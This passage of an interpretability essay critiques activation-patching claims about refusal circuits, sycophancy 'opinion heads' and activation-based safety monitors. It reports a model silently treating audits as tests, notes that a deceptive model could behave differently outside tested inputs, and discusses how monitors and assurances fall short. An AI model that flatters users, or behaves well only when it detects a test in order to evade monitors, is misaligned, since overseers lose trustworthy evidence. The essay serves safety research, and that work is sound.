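Kadu and colleagues offer a checklist for the patching itself. Before using the scores, researchers should decide which formulas to consider and how to summarise each component's output. They should record the internal states that the patches produce as well as the scores, and use the same range of replacement values for any two designs they compare. They should test any fitted formula on combinations of patches that were not used to fit it. To claim that an effect carries over, they should run the four-point transport test, with margins set beforehand, and measure the numerical noise. The statistics should treat heads, prompts or templates as the units, because hundreds of patches on one prompt are not hundreds of independent results.

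This nine-line template combines these proposals with the earlier results on graphs, interactions and rival explanations. The right-hand column shows it filled in for Name Mover head 9.9 in GPT-2 small.

| What to state | Entry for head 9.9 |
|---|---|
| The graph, and what was frozen | Heads and MLPs as nodes; everything after the head recomputes |
| Input contrast | IOI prompts against prompts with three unrelated names |
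| Receiver and metric | Everything that reads the head; logit difference |
| State of the other paths | Clean for noising, corrupted for denoising |
| Noising and denoising effects | 0.294 and 2.575 |
| Interaction | −2.281 |
| Joint-patching test | Changing an S-Inhibition head alters a Name Mover's effect by 2.62 per cent in the median run, with the Name Mover's output held fixed |
| Rivals not excluded | Which components make up for the head in the clean run; whether the head's input comes by the published route |
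| Range of inputs | 1,000 pairs of template prompts, one model |

Head 9.9 is often described as copying the right name to the output. The template supports a longer description: on IOI prompts, restoring the head raises the logit difference by 2.58 when the rest of the model is processing unrelated names, but removing the head lowers the difference by only 0.29 when the rest of the model is intact.

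### Refusal: from attention to MLPs

Weng, He and colleagues (2026) propose in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* that attention layers recognise a harmful request and later MLPs turn that recognition into a refusal. The template is meant for claims like this. They studied 18 pairs of Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Each pair consisted of a base model and a version trained further to follow instructions and refuse harmful ones.

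To measure recognition, they trained linear classifiers to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones using what each attention layer or MLP adds to the residual stream. To measure refusal, they converted the residual stream h at each depth into logits, as if it were the final layer, and computed

R(h) = log Σ exp(logits of refusal words) − log Σ exp(logits of compliance words)

A component "writes refusal" to the extent that adding its output raises R more for harmful prompts than for harmless ones.

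Attention outputs were easier to classify than MLP outputs in all 36 models. Further training made the MLPs write more towards refusal in all 18 pairs, and the median share of positive MLP writing in the last quarter of the network rose from 23 to 64 per cent. Harmfulness did not become systematically easier to detect. The MLPs favoured refusal words over comparable sets of other words by a factor of 4.2 after training, compared with 1.1 before, so they were not simply writing more of everything.

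These measurements show where information is readable and where it becomes visible as refusal, but they don't show a path. R detects only signals already in the form of output words. A middle layer that prepares a refusal in some other form would score zero, so R favours late components. The base and trained models also received differently formatted prompts. When Weng and colleagues used identical inputs and positions for six pairs, the MLPs' writing still increased, but its location varied between models.

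The evidence for a connection comes from interventions. They altered the output of earlier attention layers, which changed the final value of R, and then reset the later MLPs to their clean outputs. This removed much of the change, and substantially more than resetting the corresponding later attention layers did. If A and A′ are the original and altered attention outputs, and M(A) and M(A′) are the MLP outputs that follow from them, the part removed is

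Y(A′, M(A′)) − Y(A′, M(A))

This includes any interaction between the altered attention outputs and the MLPs, so using the altered MLP outputs with the original attention outputs could produce a different figure.

In the template's terms, the evidence supports the claim that changing earlier attention outputs shifts a refusal score computed before the model answers, and that much of this shift depends on later MLPs changing too. It also supports the contrast between MLPs and attention, but not the single pathway in the title, because the reset blocks every route through any later MLP and the MLPs also carry information about harmfulness. The result concerns a score, so the model's actual refusals need a separate measurement.

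### Refusal: a shared cause

Chu and colleagues make a narrower claim, about particular detection heads and refusal heads. Their patch from harmless to harmful prompts, described earlier, closed 19.5 to 34.6 per cent of the gap in five of six models. The reverse patch, which put harmful outputs into a harmless prompt, closed 39.4 to 70.6 per cent.

These are the noising and denoising effects, so the template includes the difference between them. The smallest denoising effect is larger than the largest noising effect, so the interaction is negative in all five models, by at least 4.8 percentage points. The most likely reason is redundancy, as with the Name Movers.

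The results rule out a shared upstream cause as the whole explanation, because if it were, changing only the detection heads would have had no effect. But at least 65 per cent of the gap remained when the detection heads carried harmless values, so something else was keeping the refusal heads active. A shared cause could be responsible for much of that remainder, so Chu and colleagues go too far in concluding that the results rule one out.

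The first line of the template would also have helped here. The paper describes swapping the detection heads' output "while holding all other computation fixed". This could mean that the components between the two groups were frozen, which would isolate the direct connection, or that they recomputed normally. The discussion mentions only upstream computation as fixed, which suggests that these components recomputed and that the result is a total effect over all routes.

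A more exact claim would be that in five of six models, the detection heads influence the refusal heads by one or more routes and account for a fifth to a third of the refusal heads' response on harmful prompts. This claim is still useful to a developer, and it implies that the refusal heads may be active even when the detection heads are not.

### Sycophancy: opinions and answers

Sycophantic agreement is a model's tendency to drop a correct answer when the user states a wrong one. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) patched whole layers between prompts with and without a user's opinion. Patching out the opinion's effect cut sycophancy by 36 per cent in a Llama model, and the reverse patch raised it to 47 per cent. The paper concluded that representations in late layers "causally produce sycophancy".

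A control in a later study, *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026), shows why this is too strong. The study used three versions of multiple-choice science questions. The plain version includes no user opinion. In the deceptive version, the user names a wrong answer. The label-swapped version also includes no user opinion, but the correct answer and a wrong one exchange letters, so the model should choose a different letter because the correct answer has moved.

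They patched the last token's residual stream from the plain version into each of the other two. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, patches from layer 17 onwards restored the original letter in both cases. Late layers therefore hold the chosen answer, whether or not flattery influenced it, and patching them replaces the answer. In the deceptive version, patches began to have an effect around layer 12, where patches into the label-swapped version still did nothing.

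The same comparison separated late heads from early ones. The effects of late heads in the two versions had a correlation of 0.85, but for early heads the correlation was only 0.26, and some early heads had a large effect only when there was an opinion. Chen and colleagues call these opinion heads. Disabling a small number of them removed most of the sycophancy in Llama while barely reducing accuracy on plain questions. Eight of the ten strongest heads were the same on a quiz without multiple-choice letters.

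This is careful work, and the central finding survives the template well. We could word it as follows. On questions that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answers correctly unless the user suggests a wrong answer, a small set of early heads carries the user's stated answer to the last token, and disabling these heads restores many of the correct answers. Several broader claims are weaker:

- The study's diagram shows the opinion biasing the later heads that retrieve the answer. The head patches change what every later component receives, so they do not isolate that route.
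- In the Mistral and Gemma models, the opinion signal is spread over more heads, so "a sparse set" describes Llama best.
- When the user only asks "Are you sure?", a different set of heads suppresses the original answer. The opinion heads are therefore part of one mechanism for sycophancy, and there is at least one more.
- The questions were all ones on which the model had changed its answer. The results don't tell us what the same heads do when the model holds firm.

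The label-swapped control also suggests another explanation for Pandey's finding that sycophancy and lying share a circuit. In three models with up to 8 billion parameters, the effects of patching individual heads on the two behaviours correlated at 0.49 to 0.93. Heads that deliver any answer, whatever its content, could produce such a correlation. Chen and colleagues note that earlier studies, including Pandey's, rarely separate these heads from heads that carry the opinion. A comparison with an honest change of answer would show how much of the overlap is specific to agreeing with or stating something false.

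### What a monitor needs

A monitor that raises an alarm based on a model's activations needs a signal that reliably predicts the behaviour, including on the inputs it will receive in use. The signal doesn't have to lie on the only path to that behaviour. Joshi and colleagues make a similar point about how precisely a method must identify a model's internal variables. A yes-or-no classifier still works if the method recovers them only in a stretched or mixed form, but editing a piece of knowledge requires separating it from everything else.

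Weng and colleagues tested this use. Their tool, Sentinel, combines the recognition signal from attention with the refusal signal from the MLPs to decide, before the model answers, whether to add a reminder about safety, helpfulness or both. Across eight models, the average of three error rates was 30.3 per cent, compared with 39.5 for the best fixed reminder and 61.6 with no reminder. Using only one of the signals gave 38.1 or 35.0, depending on the signal. These rates are high because the test deliberately included many requests on which the models had already failed. The result depends only on the signals being informative, not on the proposed pathway being correct. The test kept different versions of the same request together, so it measures performance on new requests, but it does not establish that the signals would work on an unfamiliar style of request.

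Anthropic similarly distinguishes prediction from full explanation when describing its own tools. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (December 2026) explained that its interpretability team had moved away from its long-term aim of fully understanding models' mechanisms, which had proved difficult, and towards safety work that could produce results within about 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading their outputs may catch less. Tools that translate activations into text have made more progress, and Anthropic already bases some of its production monitors on them, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main line of defence.

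*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes one such tool, which is built from two copies of a language model. One copy describes an activation in words, and the other tries to reconstruct it from the description. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the tool revealed cases in which the model treated a situation as a test without saying so. The researchers confirmed these cases with other methods, which matters because the tool's training rewards accurate reconstruction and doesn't directly reward true descriptions.

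This evidence supports the wording "the activations contain information that this is a test". To say that the model behaved well *because* it recognised a test, a researcher would have to remove that information and see whether the behaviour changed. To say which heads carried the information to the decision, the researcher would also need path experiments. The first claim is enough for a monitor, as long as people investigate the alarms. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute cautions that many monitoring techniques are new and that researchers do not understand their effectiveness and limits well.

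### What an edit needs

The effect an edit relies on has to persist after other parts of the model respond, so noising is the relevant measurement for disabling a component. For strengthening one, denoising may be a better measure, but only if the rest of the model will be in the corrupted state when the change matters. Across the five models of Chu and colleagues, the two measurements differ by a factor that ranges from just over 1 to more than 3, so a developer who used the wrong one could badly misjudge an edit's effect.

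The transport test is also most useful here, for example when a developer disables the opinion heads and later retrains another part of the model or makes a second edit. Joshi and colleagues cite work showing that edits can stop working when someone rephrases the prompt, and that several edits may not combine as expected. Before relying on two edits, a developer should measure them separately and together.

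A claim should state side effects separately. Chen and colleagues measured accuracy on plain questions as well as sycophancy, which makes their result more useful for editing than one that reports only the reduction in sycophancy. Testing whether the model still accepts a user's correct statements would make the result more useful still, since a head that carries wrong opinions may also carry right ones.

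### What an assurance needs

Claims that a harmful mechanism is absent are the hardest to support. One good experiment can be enough to show that a path exists, but showing that no path produces a behaviour requires evidence that covers every route, including those that become active only when others fail. In the earlier example of a majority vote, a search that stopped at pairs would find nothing. The sycophancy results give a real example, where a test of the opinion heads could find no sycophantic mechanism while the model still gave in to "Are you sure?".

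A statistical bound applies only to the declared range of prompts and interventions. If a researcher runs 1,000 independent tests and finds no failure, the failure rate on the tested distribution is below about 0.3 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. A deceptive model might behave differently in exactly the cases outside that distribution. *Whatever the Odds* (Henry, 2026) quotes Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind and is hopeful about using these methods to demonstrate misalignment, but adds that "failure to do so tells us little".

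Testing the whole residual stream at one depth partly addresses the problem of covering all routes, because no route bypasses it. But the test would have to recognise the dangerous information in whatever form the model stores it, and a classifier that detects nothing may have been designed to detect the wrong form. Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the risks of using interpretability for safety. An honest assurance would therefore be worded "we found no such mechanism using these methods on these inputs", followed by the routes that nobody tested.

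### The cost of being precise

Once a claim names its components, checking it takes little extra compute. Noising, denoising and their interaction take four runs per pair of prompts, and the transport test adds two, so 400 pairs need 2,400 runs. The search that led to the claim is much larger. Patching each of the 1,024 attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct once on the same prompts takes more than 400,000 runs, so the check adds less than one per cent to the total.

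Testing every possible interaction can be impractical. Even GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads, and Pandey found it intractable to patch even individual heads in models with 32 billion parameters or more on the available hardware. Requiring joint tests for every pair would mostly favour laboratories with the most computing power, so it makes more sense to require them only for the parts of a mechanism that someone intends to change or rely on.

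Authors may also fill in the form without thinking. Lin and Liu expect some of this and suggest that reviewers look for assumptions that could turn out to be false. Their proposal also exempts papers that avoid causal language, so an author could replace "causes" with "is involved in" and leave readers with the same impression. The template is harder to evade because it requires authors to report numbers and frozen components whichever verb they choose.

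A more basic objection is that understanding mechanisms is the wrong goal. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind's interpretability team turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving safety problems directly and measuring progress by experiment. On this view, success on a well-chosen test task is enough to show that a method is useful. Joshi and colleagues reply that such success is informative only if it rules out internal explanations that would pass the test but fail in use.

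The reply is right about edits and assurances, which have to hold in situations nobody has tested. It applies less to monitors, because a developer can often test a monitor on new kinds of data without knowing why it works. Listing the rival explanations that haven't been ruled out still helps the developer choose that data. For example, the finding that the model uses different heads for plain pushback than for a stated opinion is a reason to test a sycophancy monitor on conversations in which the user objects without naming an answer.
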